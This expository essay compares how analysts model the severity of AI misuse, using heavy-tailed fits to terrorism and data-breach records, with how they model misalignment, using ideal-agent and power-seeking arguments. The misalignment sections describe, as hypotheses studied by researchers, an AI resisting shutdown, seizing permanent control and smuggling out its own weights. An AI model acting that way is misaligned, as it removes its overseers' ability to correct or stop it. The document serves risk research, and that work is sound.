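# Loss Statistics and Ideal Agents: Two Ways of Modelling How Severe AI Misuse and Misalignment Could Be

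## Two severity patterns and the suspicion that method produces them

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) commonly divide them into misuse and misalignment. Misuse is when people deliberately use an AI system to do harm, such as a criminal group writing ransomware with a chatbot's help. Misalignment is when an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Writers on the two risks tend to expect misuse to cause many small harms and fewer large ones, with no natural limit on their size. They tend to expect misalignment either to do very little harm or to end in a catastrophe from which humanity does not recover. The first expectation draws on statistics about past attacks and losses, and the second on reasoning about ideal goal-pursuing agents, so some of the contrast may come from the methods rather than the risks themselves.

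The definitions of misuse and misalignment separate them by cause, so they do not settle how severe each could be. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes the two risks by adversary. In misuse the adversary is the user, and in misalignment it is the AI system, which takes actions that it knows the developer did not intend. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also classifies risks by cause and treats severity as a separate question. The categories can also overlap. Google DeepMind gives the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which involves both misuse and misalignment.

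### How to draw severity

A severity distribution describes how probability spreads over the possible sizes of harm. Analysts usually plot it as a curve of exceedance probability, the chance that harm is at least a given size. A textbook example in TU Delft's *Risk Curve* describes a system with two possible accidents. One kills 10 people and has a probability of 1 in 100 per year, and the other kills 100 and has a probability of 1 in 1,000 per year. The chance of at least 10 deaths in a year is 1.1%, and the chance of at least 100 is 0.1%. Each accident adds 0.1 deaths per year to the average, but few people would treat them as the same problem. For this reason, Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, objected to defining risk as probability times consequence. They held that the risk is the whole curve and that its average leaves out too much.

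In a heavy-tailed distribution, very large events are rare but far more likely than under a bell curve or an exponential decline. The standard example is the power law, in which the probability of an event of at least a given size is proportional to that size raised to the power minus k. A smaller k, called the tail exponent, means a heavier tail. (Some papers instead give the exponent of the probability density, which is k plus 1.) If k = 1, then out of 10,000 attacks that each harm at least 10 people, about 1,000 harm at least 100, 100 harm at least 1,000, ten harm at least 10,000, and one harms at least 100,000. Under an exponential decline with the same one-in-ten chance of reaching 100 people, the chance of reaching 1,000 would be one in a hundred billion rather than one in a hundred. Under the power law, the nine or so attacks that harm between 10,000 and 100,000 people do as much harm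 in total as the 9,000 that harm fewer than 100. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) predicts that damage per attack will roughly follow this pattern, which it calls "fat-tailed".

A bimodal distribution has two separate peaks. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that some future AI system with unintended aims will harm fewer than 1,000 people, a 9% chance that it will harm more than a billion, and a 1% chance that the number will fall in between. The exceedance probability is then 10% at a thousand people and still 9% at a billion, whereas the power law above falls a millionfold over the same range. On a graph, the power law slopes downward, while the forecaster's curve is nearly flat between a steep drop at each end.

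The position of the upper peak depends on how severity is measured. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, counts the permanent and unintentional disempowerment of nearly all humans as an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures still open to humanity. An AI system could do that without killing anyone, which would put the event at the top of a scale of lost value but at zero on a scale of deaths. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as different kinds of existential catastrophe, and denies that they lie along one line. A claim of two peaks therefore needs a stated measure, and misuse statistics, which count deaths or money, may use a different one.

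### The source of the all-or-nothing claim

Gordon Worley first made an explicit version of the bimodal claim in an online post, then built a paper on it, *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (Worley, 2018). The paper is about how to align artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as broadly capable as people, so that it serves human interests. Worley puts most outcomes "around the poles of total success and existential, catastrophic failure". The paper takes this idea as a premise, crediting it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and offers no argument for it, no data and no model that would produce two peaks.

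Worley bases a research policy on that premise. A researcher can wrongly reject an alignment scheme that would have worked, or wrongly accept one that will fail. Because the first mistake causes some delay and the second may lead to ruin, Worley would rather the field reject good research programmes than accept bad ones. This argument depends heavily on the shape of the distribution. If a failed scheme could lead to any outcome between ruin and success, a wrong acceptance would often do only moderate harm, and a little extra risk might be worth taking for speed. If those two outcomes are the only ones possible, the only thing left to compare is the probability of success.

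Worley recommends the policy only "all else equal", and other considerations can outweigh it. One of the paper's two test cases is whether researchers should assume that AGI will have a mind. The policy alone favours assuming that it will not, because methods that work on algorithms and behaviour should also work on a system with a mind. Worley nevertheless recommends assuming that it will. Optimising hard for a measure of good behaviour tends to make the measure diverge from good behaviour itself, and Worley thinks this would probably make methods that don't assume a mind fail anyway. Competition can also outweigh the policy, because a developer who holds out for a scheme with a 99% chance of working gains little if a careless rival finishes first.

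In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue against this idea, which they call "Dichotomy" and define more exactly as the view that the difference intelligent life of human origin makes to the value of the universe is very strongly bimodal, whatever anyone does. They point out that Bostrom himself said the concept of existential risk is useful to the extent that likely futures are either very good or very bad. They are writing about the value of the whole future, not just harm from AI, but two of their objections also apply here. First, different groups may divide the future's resources among themselves in shares of any size, so the total value can also be of any size. Second, someone who does not know which theory of the future is right should average over the theories, and as Forethought's *Against Maxipok* explains, averaging a two-peaked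 distribution with an ordinary one fills in the middle. For example, giving equal weight to the 90/1/9 forecast above and a forecast with 40% in the middle range raises the middle from 1% to 20.5%.

### The two methods

Actuarial modelling uses a record of past losses to estimate how often losses occur and how large they are. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) borrows its simplest form, the compound Poisson process, from insurance. Events arrive at random at a steady average rate, each brings a loss Z, and the total loss by time t is Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t), where N(t) is the number of events so far. The model assumes stationarity, meaning that the average rate of events and the distribution of losses stay the same over time. The analyst must also specify that distribution, which requires some idea of what can go wrong. Carpenter and colleagues think this is the central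 difficulty for the most advanced AI, because many of the possible harms have neither happened nor occurred to anyone. They call inferring future risks only from past experience the Lucretius problem. Still, terrorism and cybercrime have left long records, and analysts who fit curves to them generally report heavy tails.

Agent-theoretic modelling needs no record of past losses. It derives behaviour from the goals, options and beliefs of an ideal agent, which always takes the action with the highest expected value by its own goals. The analyst supposes that an AI system has some goal, asks which actions would serve it, and works out what follows for everyone else. In models of takeover, where the system permanently removes human control over it and over the world's main resources, the system tends either to hold back or to take everything. Worley's paper draws on the same tradition. It says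 that AGI can very likely be described by a utility function, a consistent numerical ranking of outcomes, but it uses this to discuss conflicts between human values and not to derive the two peaks.

### Frequencies, theory and judgement

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, identify only three things that could justify a probability to a sceptic: past frequencies, theory, and the forecaster's own judgement. Car insurers use the accident frequencies of similar drivers, and can tolerate an estimate that would change by 20% with a different comparison group. Where no such group exists, a reliable theory can take its place. Scientists use both frequencies and theory to estimate the risk of asteroid impacts. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency varies with size, so they can extrapolate to impacts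 that nobody has seen.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of the risk of human extinction by AI can rest only on judgement, because there is neither a comparison group nor a dependable theory. They cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. Kaplan and Garrick would still have seen some use in such numbers, because they wrote that where data run short, "there is nothing else one can do but use probability". Their argument supports stating beliefs as numbers, but it gives no reason to trust any particular number.

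The misuse curve relies on more than frequencies, and the misalignment curve on more than theory. Extending a curve from ordinary attacks to attacks a thousand times larger resembles what scientists do with asteroids, but without physics to support the extrapolation. An ideal-agent model can predict what a system would do given certain goals and odds of success, but the probability that a real system will have those goals and face those odds has to come from elsewhere, usually judgement. In the 90/1/9 forecast, theory might explain why so little probability falls in the middle, but it would not supply the 9% figure.

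### Many events or one outcome

The two curves also describe different quantities. Kaplan and Garrick reserve "frequency" for the results of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief, which can concern a one-time event. They connect the two with a lottery in which someone draws blindly from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 means the confidence a person has that the coupon drawn will be numbered 632 or lower. That person can then use 0.632 to express the same confidence about the result of tomorrow's horse race.

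"One attack in a hundred harms at least 1,000 people" is a frequency in a population of attacks, and the next few thousand attacks could show it to be wrong. We have no population of civilisations in which to count how many lost control of their machines, so "there is a 9% chance of near-total catastrophe" is a degree of belief about one outcome. Two peaks in such a belief may reflect only ignorance. Someone who thinks alignment will prove either easy or practically impossible, and cannot tell which, will have a two-peaked forecast even though they would be nearly sure of the outcome if they knew which was true.

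This does not explain the whole contrast. If we turn the power law from the earlier example into a belief about a single outcome, the worst attack of a decade in a world with 1,000 independent attacks a year, the chance that this attack harms at least 100,000 people is 63%. The chance is about 10% for at least a million people and about 1% for at least ten million. The curve still tapers, with no second peak. Two peaks for misalignment must therefore come from a further assumption about the system or the world.

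Experts' beliefs do not reliably show an empty middle either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts to spread probability over five levels of severity for each of 24 AI risks. They put substantial probability on the middle levels as well as the top one. The paper presents these figures as a summary of belief, not as calibrated frequencies. But the scale's top level begins at a million deaths or $100 billion, so it is too coarse to show a gap between a very large disaster and the end of humanity.

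### The hypothesis and its rivals

The suspicion, in testable form, is that the choice of method produces the contrast. Loss statistics fit a tapering curve to a record of past losses, while ideal-agent reasoning derives thresholds from an agent's goals. Anyone who applies the first to misuse and the second to misalignment will therefore find the contrast, whatever the risks are really like. A rival explanation is that the processes themselves differ. Misuse comes from many people of unequal skill, money and luck, and other people can usually stop them. A capable enough AI system might remove the means of stopping it, and then there is no obvious reason for the damage to halt halfway. Both explanations could be partly right.

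If the methods cause the patterns, misalignment incidents should show a heavy tail when an analyst fits them as an insurer would, and misuse should become all-or-nothing when the attackers in the model are ideal strategists. If the underlying processes cause the patterns, each risk should keep its pattern under either method. If only one pattern changes, or a peak shrinks but remains, that would suggest that both method and process contribute. The misalignment result would need cautious interpretation because the record contains no takeover, and any curve fitted to small incidents will taper even if there is a second peak at higher severities.

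No published source appears to state the whole hypothesis. Worley and Bostrom present the bimodal part, the cyber-risk modellers present the heavy-tailed part, and Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the grounds for assigning probabilities without claiming that the choice among them shapes a severity curve. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which proposes common danger thresholds for AI companies, comes closest because it uses different methods for different kinds of risk. For cyber and biological misuse, it multiplies the number of attacks by the chance of success and the harm per success. This is a scenario model, which splits a path to harm into steps and gives each step a probability from data or expert judgement. For the automation of AI research, which the paper links to loss of control and other misalignment risks, it replaces expected harm with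 monitoring for jumps in the rate of AI progress. Neither method uses ideal agents.

Analysts also did not choose a method for each risk at random. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) finds that misuse has already done tangible harm, whereas the conditions that could trigger catastrophic risks, including loss of control, remain poorly understood. Analysts use loss statistics where losses have already occurred. A real difference between the processes behind the two risks could therefore have determined both the method used for each and the severity pattern, making it look as if the method caused the pattern.

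There are early signs that the patterns can change. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which looks at AI agents as an insurer would, places loss of control and, at the extreme, human extinction at the far end of a single distribution of losses. That distribution could become heavy-tailed if little is done about the worst cases. The two patterns may also be compatible. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, analyses systems that jump abruptly to a new state when a fluctuating control parameter crosses a critical value, and identifies conditions under which these jumps occur with heavy-tailed damage. An abrupt threshold could therefore underlie a heavy tail in the record of misalignment incidents.

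## How loss records are turned into heavy-tailed severity curves

The heavy-tailed model of misuse comes from a procedure that analysts also use for floods, earthquakes and forest fires. They collect past events, choose a minimum size, fit a curve to the events above it, estimate the fit's uncertainty, and calculate the probability of a larger event. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used it to ask whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 were a statistical outlier. The *Annals of Applied Statistics* printed six replies alongside their paper, which cover most of the method's weak points.

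### From a list of attacks to a probability

Clauset and Woodard took their data from the RAND-MIPT database, which lists 13,274 terrorist attacks between 1968 and 2007 that killed at least one person. They treated the attacks on New York as one event with 2,749 deaths and removed it before fitting any curves, to find out whether the other attacks would have given reason to expect it. The largest remaining event was a coordinated truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, in August 2007, which killed about 500 people.

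More than nine in ten of these attacks killed fewer than ten people, and a curve that fits small attacks well may fit large ones badly. Clauset and Woodard therefore fitted only the upper tail. They tried a range of starting points for the tail and chose ten deaths, which gave the smallest maximum gap between the fitted curve and the data. This left 994 attacks.

For a power law that starts at a threshold m, a standard formula gives the best-fitting density exponent:

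α = 1 + n / [ln(x₁/m) + ln(x₂/m) + … + ln(xₙ/m)]

n is the number of attacks at or above the threshold, and x₁ to xₙ are their death tolls. Deaths come in whole numbers, so Clauset and Woodard used a slightly different version of the formula, but above ten deaths the two give nearly the same answer. Attacks far above the threshold make the sum larger and the exponent smaller, which means a heavier tail. The result was 2.4, so the tail exponent k is 1.4.

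An attack that kills at least ten people then has a chance of (2,749/10)^−1.4, or about 1 in 2,600, of killing at least 2,749, which would make it at least as large as 9/11. Over 994 such attacks, the chance that at least one reaches that size is about 32%.

This calculation treats the exponent as known exactly, but by chance the attacks could have been different, which would have given a different exponent. Clauset and Woodard allowed for that with a technique called the bootstrap. They drew attacks at random from the list, returning each one to the pool after drawing it, until they had a new list of the same length. Some attacks therefore appeared several times and others not at all. They refitted the curve to the new list, recalculated the probability, and repeated the process 10,000 times. The average probability was 30%, and the middle 90% of the results ran from 20% to 41%. When they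 also let the threshold vary between resamples, the average rose to 35% and the range widened to 18–67%.

Clauset and Woodard then tried two other curves. Under a log-normal, the logarithm of an attack's size follows a bell curve. A stretched exponential is an exponential decline that slows down as sizes grow. Both eventually fall faster than any power law but can closely resemble one over a limited range. The log-normal gave an 11% chance of at least one attack the size of 9/11 in those forty years, and the stretched exponential gave 19%. A statistical test could not show which of the three curves fit best, so they reported a range of 11–35%, which is too high to call 9/11 an outlier.

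A forecast also needs the number of future attacks. Deadly attacks had risen from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the conflicts in Iraq and Afghanistan, so Clauset and Woodard ran their forecast for 2012–2021 at three attack rates. The table gives the chance of at least one attack as large as 9/11, with the threshold fixed at ten deaths.

| Curve | 1968–2007 | 2012–2021, at 400 deadly attacks a year | At 2,000 a year ("status quo") | At 10,000 a year |
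|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 30% | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 7% | 31% | 82% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 4% | 19% | 64% |

The status-quo forecast was thus 19–46%, but all the forecasts together run from 4% to 94%. Mohler (2013) pointed out that this spread comes less from the choice of curve than from not knowing how many attacks there will be. (Mohler's reply, like the other five, has the title *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*.)

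No single attack in those ten years killed as many people as 9/11. At the status-quo rate of attacks, that outcome was more likely than not under every curve. Its probability was 54% under the power law and 81% under the log-normal, so it favours the log-normal by only three to two. If there had been 10,000 attacks a year, the same outcome would have favoured the log-normal by more than six to one.

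The result also depends on what counts as one attack. By most estimates, Islamic State killed thousands of Yazidis around Sinjar in August 2014, over many days and in many villages. If a database had logged this as a single event, the forecast might have counted as correct. Schoenberg (2013) had already noted that with terrorism, as with earthquakes, it can be very hard to decide where one event ends and the next begins.

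### The dispute over where the tail starts

Reich and Porter (2013) refitted the same data with a generalised Pareto curve, which includes the power law as a special case but can also bend downwards and even stop at a maximum. With the threshold at ten deaths, they put the chance of a 9/11-sized attack at 9%, close to the log-normal figure. With the threshold at 50, the estimate fell to 1%, and at 100 to almost zero. They preferred the higher thresholds because the curve that started at ten seemed to overestimate the largest attacks.

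Reich and Porter doubted that all 853 attacks in the database that killed more than ten people were comparable to 9/11. They compared the problem to extreme rainfall in the southern United States, where thunderstorms produce most of the rain but tropical storms produce most of the extremes, so data on thunderstorms are a poor guide to the worst cases.

Mohler found a similar bend in the data on bombings. A single power law gave a 37% chance of a 9/11-sized bombing over the forty years. When Mohler let the exponent change at 80 deaths, the chance dropped to about 4%, although only 43 bombings killed more than 80 people. Mohler also calculated that the original curve, with a density exponent of 2.4, gives a 1% chance that the deadliest of 994 attacks kills more than about 37,000 people. That curve also covers knife and gun attacks, and Mohler asked whether one could ever kill even 10,000.

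Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the uncertainty ranges produced by Clauset and Woodard's code. They generated artificial data from known curves, ran the code on them, and counted how often the 90% range contained the true probability. It did so about 90% of the time, as it should, in four of six set-ups, but only 64% and 71% of the time in the other two.

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in their *Rejoinder*, answered that flexible curves are more likely to overfit, or fit noise as if it were a pattern, especially when a high threshold leaves few attacks to fit. They also favoured the power law because it was the only candidate with a published mechanism that could produce it in terrorism. But they conceded that there is no clear statistical way to choose between curves when moving the threshold also changes the amount of data.

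Overfitting is a fair objection to an estimate that uses only 33 attacks. But competent statisticians using the same data estimated probabilities from almost zero to 35% for an event less than six times larger than the next largest in the database. The worst AI outcomes people worry about are thousands or millions of times larger.

### Cyber losses with no finite average

Cybercrime records have produced even heavier tails. In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2008) studied 956 incidents between 2000 and 2008, mainly in the United States, in which organisations lost people's personal data. For incidents with more than about 70,000 victims, the tail exponent was 0.7 ± 0.1. They found no significant difference between businesses, universities, government agencies and medical institutions.

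If the exponent is below 1, the average loss is infinite. The reason is easiest to see when losses are grouped into bands, each covering losses ten times larger than the band below. With an exponent of 0.7, losses ten times larger are only five times rarer, so each band adds twice as much to the average as the one below it, and the total grows without limit. With terrorism's exponent of 1.4, attacks ten times larger are 25 times rarer, so each band adds only 40% as much as the one below it, and the average is finite.

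Any actual list of losses has an average, but when the exponent is 0.7, that average tends to rise as the list grows, because eventually a new record loss outweighs nearly all the earlier losses combined. Maillart and Sornette calculated that even with a constant rate of incidents, total losses would grow as time to the power 1.4, so ten years of losses would be about 25 times as large as one year's.

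Heavy-tailed losses can be a problem for insurers, who depend on pooling. If losses follow a bell curve, the average over 100 independent policies has a tenth of the spread of a single policy. *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (Pal, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves that for a class of risks with infinite averages, pooling makes the insurer's position worse. One of its examples is the Lévy distribution, which has a tail exponent of 0.5. Averaging over 100 such policies makes the spread 100 times larger.

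Maillart and Sornette traced the heavy tail to the unequal sizes of organisations. The largest losses in their data grew as the number of employees to the power 1.3. Only organisations above a certain size can therefore lose V records, and that size grows as V to the power 1/1.3, or 0.77. Organisation sizes follow Zipf's law, under which the number of organisations above a given size is inversely proportional to that size. So the share of organisations that could lose V records is proportional to V to the power −0.77, and this exponent is within the margin of error of the one they had measured for the tail. Attackers' skill adds little to this explanation, since an intruder who gets inside seems about as likely to take a great many records as a few.

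If that explanation is right, better hacking tools could increase the number of breaches without making the tail heavier. The tail would change if the tools let one attacker hit many organisations at once, because the size of a single target would no longer limit the loss.

There is much less data on financial losses than on stolen records. The data company Advisen logged 132,126 cyber incidents worldwide between 2008 and 2020. In *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021) kept only the 3,792 incidents with a known financial loss and basic facts about the company affected. Companies have good reasons not to disclose losses, so this 3% may not be typical.

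Whether the average is finite also depends on the data source. Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022), in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, used a database of more than 200,000 records of complaints to the French Gendarmerie, which polices mostly rural areas and the edges of cities. They found a heavy tail but a finite average, which makes the risk insurable in principle. A log-normal curve, which always has a finite average, can also fit the sizes of data breaches well.

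### Ceilings

Losses have an upper limit because the number of records that can be stolen, or people who can be killed, is finite. Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2016), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, looked for this limit in 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records each between 2007 and 2015. They found a limit of about 200 million records and expected it to rise by half over the next five years. Below the limit, the tail had grown heavier, with the exponent falling from 0.57 to 0.37.

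This ceiling was exceeded within the year, when Yahoo disclosed in September 2016 that hackers had stolen data from 500 million accounts. In 2017, the company raised its count for a separate breach to three billion accounts. A ceiling estimated from past losses mostly reflects what attackers have managed to do so far.

World population is a firmer limit. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, examined 565 wars and similar conflicts since the year 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. The tail looked heavy enough for an infinite average, which is impossible for deaths. Their solution was to stretch the scale. They expressed each death toll Y as an equivalent share of today's population H, and replaced it with

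Z = L − H ln[(H − Y)/(H − L)]

where L is the smallest death toll that counts. For small wars, Z and Y are almost equal. The worst conflict on their list killed 19% of humanity, which becomes 21% on the new scale. A war that killed 99% would become about 460%, and one that killed everyone would become infinite. Cirillo and Taleb could then fit an ordinary unbounded tail to Z and convert the result back into deaths. The average came out finite, but at least 1.5 times the average of the recorded wars, because even two thousand years is too short a period to contain a fair share of the worst ones.

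The limit makes little difference until a war kills a large part of humanity. A death toll of one billion becomes only 1.08 billion on the stretched scale, so it is nearly as likely with the limit as without it. The limit can therefore make the average finite without making very large disasters much less likely.

### Extending the curve to eight billion deaths

If the terrorism exponent of 1.4 held for attacks of any size, an attack that killed 8 billion people, 2.9 million times as many as 9/11, would be about a billionth as likely as one the size of 9/11 (2.9 million to the power −1.4 is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰). With 2,000 deadly attacks a year, the chance of such an attack would be roughly one in 20 billion per year.

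The estimated likelihood of an extreme attack depends heavily on the tail exponent, and Clauset and Woodard's paper contains several. The exponent was 0.93 for international attacks alone, which makes an attack that kills everyone about a millionth as likely as another 9/11. It was 1.91 for a second database with a broader definition of terrorism, which makes such an attack one two-trillionth as likely. No attack on record is large enough to show which exponent is closer to the truth at that scale.

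Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, made this kind of calculation for biological attacks under the heading "Naive Power Law Extrapolation". They used a tail exponent of 0.5 for chemical and biological terrorism, which makes an attack ten times larger only about three times rarer. The chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people is then (5 billion)^−0.5, or 0.000014. They assumed one attack a year and a 10% chance that a disaster of that size would lead to extinction, which gives an annual extinction risk of 1.4 in a million.

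For war, they used an exponent of 0.41, one new war every two years, and a one-in-ten chance that the deaths would be caused by biological weapons. With the same one-in-ten chance that extinction would follow, the annual risk was 5 in 10 million. If they had used an exponent of 1.4 instead of 0.5 for terrorism, the terrorism estimate would have been about 500 million times smaller.

The terrorism estimate could be wrong in either direction. The curve starts at one death, but of the 42 bioterrorism incidents from 1972 to 2014 that Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite, only the American anthrax letters of 2001 killed anyone, so one attack a year is far too many to use with it. The estimate could also be too low, because they say historical data leave out the main source of future risk, which is technology that could put advanced bioweapons within reach of many more people. They also report an informal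 survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk. The median answer was a 2% chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100, more than a hundred times what their extrapolation for terrorism gives for a century.

### Why no second peak can appear

All three curves in the terrorism study fall smoothly above the threshold. So does the tapered power law that Schoenberg suggested borrowing from seismology, which drops faster at the top and might have made 9/11 an outlier. Clauset and Woodard's method can detect a separate class of enormous attacks if one has already happened, because the fitted curve will give that attack a negligible probability. They would have called 9/11 statistically unlikely if its estimated probability had been below about 1%. The method can't detect a kind of attack that has never happened, because the data contain no examples of it.

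Suppose there had been, alongside ordinary terrorism, a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that killed nearly everyone. There would still be a 96% chance of no such attack in forty years, and in that case the database would look just as it does now. An analyst would fit the same curve and estimate the chance at 1 in 20 billion per year, which would be too low by a factor of 20 million. The taper at the far end of a misuse curve is therefore an assumption the analyst brings to the data.

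A hard ceiling can produce a small second peak without any new kind of attack. If a power law gives some probability to attacks that would kill more people than exist, all of that probability moves to the outcome in which everyone dies. With an exponent of 0.5, that outcome would be nearly half as likely as all the attacks that kill between a tenth of humanity and everyone, and with an exponent of 1.4 it would be only 4% as likely. In both cases the range just below the ceiling has more probability than the ceiling itself, so there is no gap like the one in the 90/1/9 forecast for misalignment.

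### What happens when the process changes

Clauset and Woodard also treat every death toll as an independent draw from one unchanging distribution. They admit that this assumption is unlikely to hold in the long term, as technology, population and politics change. Gill (2013) thought it failed even within the forty years they studied, when home-grown terrorism faded in Western Europe and new campaigns began in Eastern Europe and India.

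White (2013) used assassinations of American presidents to show how badly history can mislead. In 1864 no president had been assassinated, so a forecaster who relied on the record would have expected none in the next forty years, but there were three. A forecaster in 1902 who extrapolated from those forty years would have expected five in the twentieth century, but there was one.

The rate of attacks and the distribution of their sizes can also change separately. Maillart and Sornette found that the rate of data breaches grew explosively until July 2006 while the distribution of sizes stayed the same. Wheatley and colleagues later found that the rate of large breaches was fairly steady while the tail of the size distribution was getting heavier.

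AI could affect both the number of attacks and the shape of the severity curve. If it allowed ten times as many people to carry out the same kinds of attack, the expected number of attacks would rise tenfold at every size, and the curve would keep its shape. If it instead lowered terrorism's tail exponent from 1.4 to 1.2, the expected number of attacks with at least ten deaths would stay the same, but attacks the size of 9/11 would become three times as likely, and attacks that kill 8 billion people about 60 times as likely. A few years of data on small attacks would be enough to detect the tenfold rise but could easily miss the change in the exponent.

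The databases contain only attacks that people failed to stop, so fitting a curve to them assumes past levels of policing and security. Schoenberg added that forecasts of human behaviour can change that behaviour, since people who take a warning seriously may prevent what it predicts. Attackers also adapt, which is one reason some terrorism insurers use game theory.

### Who applies these tails to AI misuse

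No published work appears to argue that a tail fitted to past terrorism or cybercrime will also hold for AI misuse. The terrorism and data-breach studies predate today's AI systems. Millett and Snyder-Beattie extrapolate to extinction, but they study biological weapons and offer the result as a rough guess until someone builds a better model. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* comes closest, predicting "fat-tailed" damage per attack, but models of that kind rely on expert judgement to estimate the effect of AI.

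Heavy-tailed severity curves for AI misuse therefore rest largely on an analogy with older harms. The analogy is reasonable where AI helps the same sorts of criminals attack the same sorts of organisations, because the size of the target would still limit most losses. It is much weaker for engineered pandemics, because recorded biological attacks have caused very few deaths from which to estimate a tail, and a pathogen that spreads from person to person can do harm far beyond the attacker's original target.

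## How models of an ideal agent produce all-or-nothing outcomes

Because there are no past takeovers to fit a curve to, people who model misalignment usually reason from the goals of an ideal agent. Power helps with almost any goal, including goals that have nothing to do with people, and the agent would lose all its power if people shut it down. As long as they can do so, it has a reason to stop them, and the surest way is to take control permanently. The agent complies or takes over, depending on which is worth more to it, so the outcome is either little harm with people still in charge or a permanent loss of human control.

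Most of the mathematical work concerns the early steps of this argument, which are about power and shutdown. The two end states appear in a later step, where the agent chooses between complying and taking over.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Instrumental convergence is the claim that some means, such as staying alive or gaining resources, serve a very wide range of goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave a version of it for Markov decision processes, a standard model in machine learning. In this model, an agent moves between a finite number of states. Each state gives a reward, and the agent's action there determines the next state, sometimes with an element of chance. A discount factor g, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the optimal policy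 yields the most reward.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the amount an optimal agent could expect to collect from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

Power(x) = [(1 − g)/g] × average of [V(x) − R(x)]

Here V(x) is the value of the best policy starting from state x, and R(x) is the reward for being in x now, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction at the front keeps the total from growing without limit as g approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that people have shut down is stuck in one state, so its power is 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

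The result about shutdown comes from counting the ways to shuffle rewards among states. Suppose the agent cares about its average reward in the long run and could stay forever in any of several states, one of which is being shut down. Turner and colleagues prove that, whatever the rewards are, at least as many shuffles favour ending up in another of these states as favour shutdown. If the agent could stay forever in any of 1,000 states and all the rewards differ, shutdown is best in only one shuffle in 1,000. In the video game Pac-Man, where the game ends when a ghost catches the player, most shuffles therefore favour avoiding the ghosts, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real scoring.

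The theorem covers only optimal policies in finite environments, but real agents are rarely optimal and seldom see the whole state of the world. A related theorem also covers agents that discount the future, but it requires symmetries that few environments have. More power is also not always the better choice. In one example from Turner and colleagues, moving to the more powerful state is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions.

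They also say that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power, and they only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others. So the theorem supports the claim that many goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, but it does not show that the agent would take over the world to do so.

### What the critics dispute

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help Gallow with many goals, but Gallow doesn't try to become a billionaire, because the attempt would take too much time and might well fail. Whether an AI seeks power likewise depends on the downsides of trying, the chance of success and its other options.

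Gallow then imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, draws its desires at random, and works out which choices those desires would favour. In a one-off choice between two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. In more complicated decisions, Sia is biased towards options with more predictable results and options that leave it more choices later, and often towards keeping its current desires. But Gallow finds no general bias towards surviving or acquiring resources.

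A bias towards more choices can even work against survival. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. If Sia's desires are random, it is more likely to pull the trigger, because more of the possible plans begin that way.

Gallow disagrees with Turner and colleagues partly because Gallow's agent can care about its own actions as well as their results. An AI that wants to calculate digits of pi might then dislike stopping to fight humanity, even if victory would bring it more computers.

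Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power would help many agents reach their goals but points out that a catastrophe requires much more. Many agents would have to pursue power, and pursue it so far that humanity permanently lost control. Most people want money, but few rob banks, because they care about other things too.

Thorstad also shows how easy it is to turn the counting argument around. Suppose that developers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most shuffles favour going there, so developers could make AI safe by building a Dreamland. A clever agent would presumably see that all of Dreamland's states are much the same as being shut down. But then the number of states is not a good guide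 to what the agent would do, either in this case or in the original argument.

A further problem is that an agent acts on the goals it has, so the other goals it might have had matter only if training could easily have produced them. Thorstad thinks an AI that can learn values, even imperfectly, is unlikely to end up with a random shuffle of good ones.

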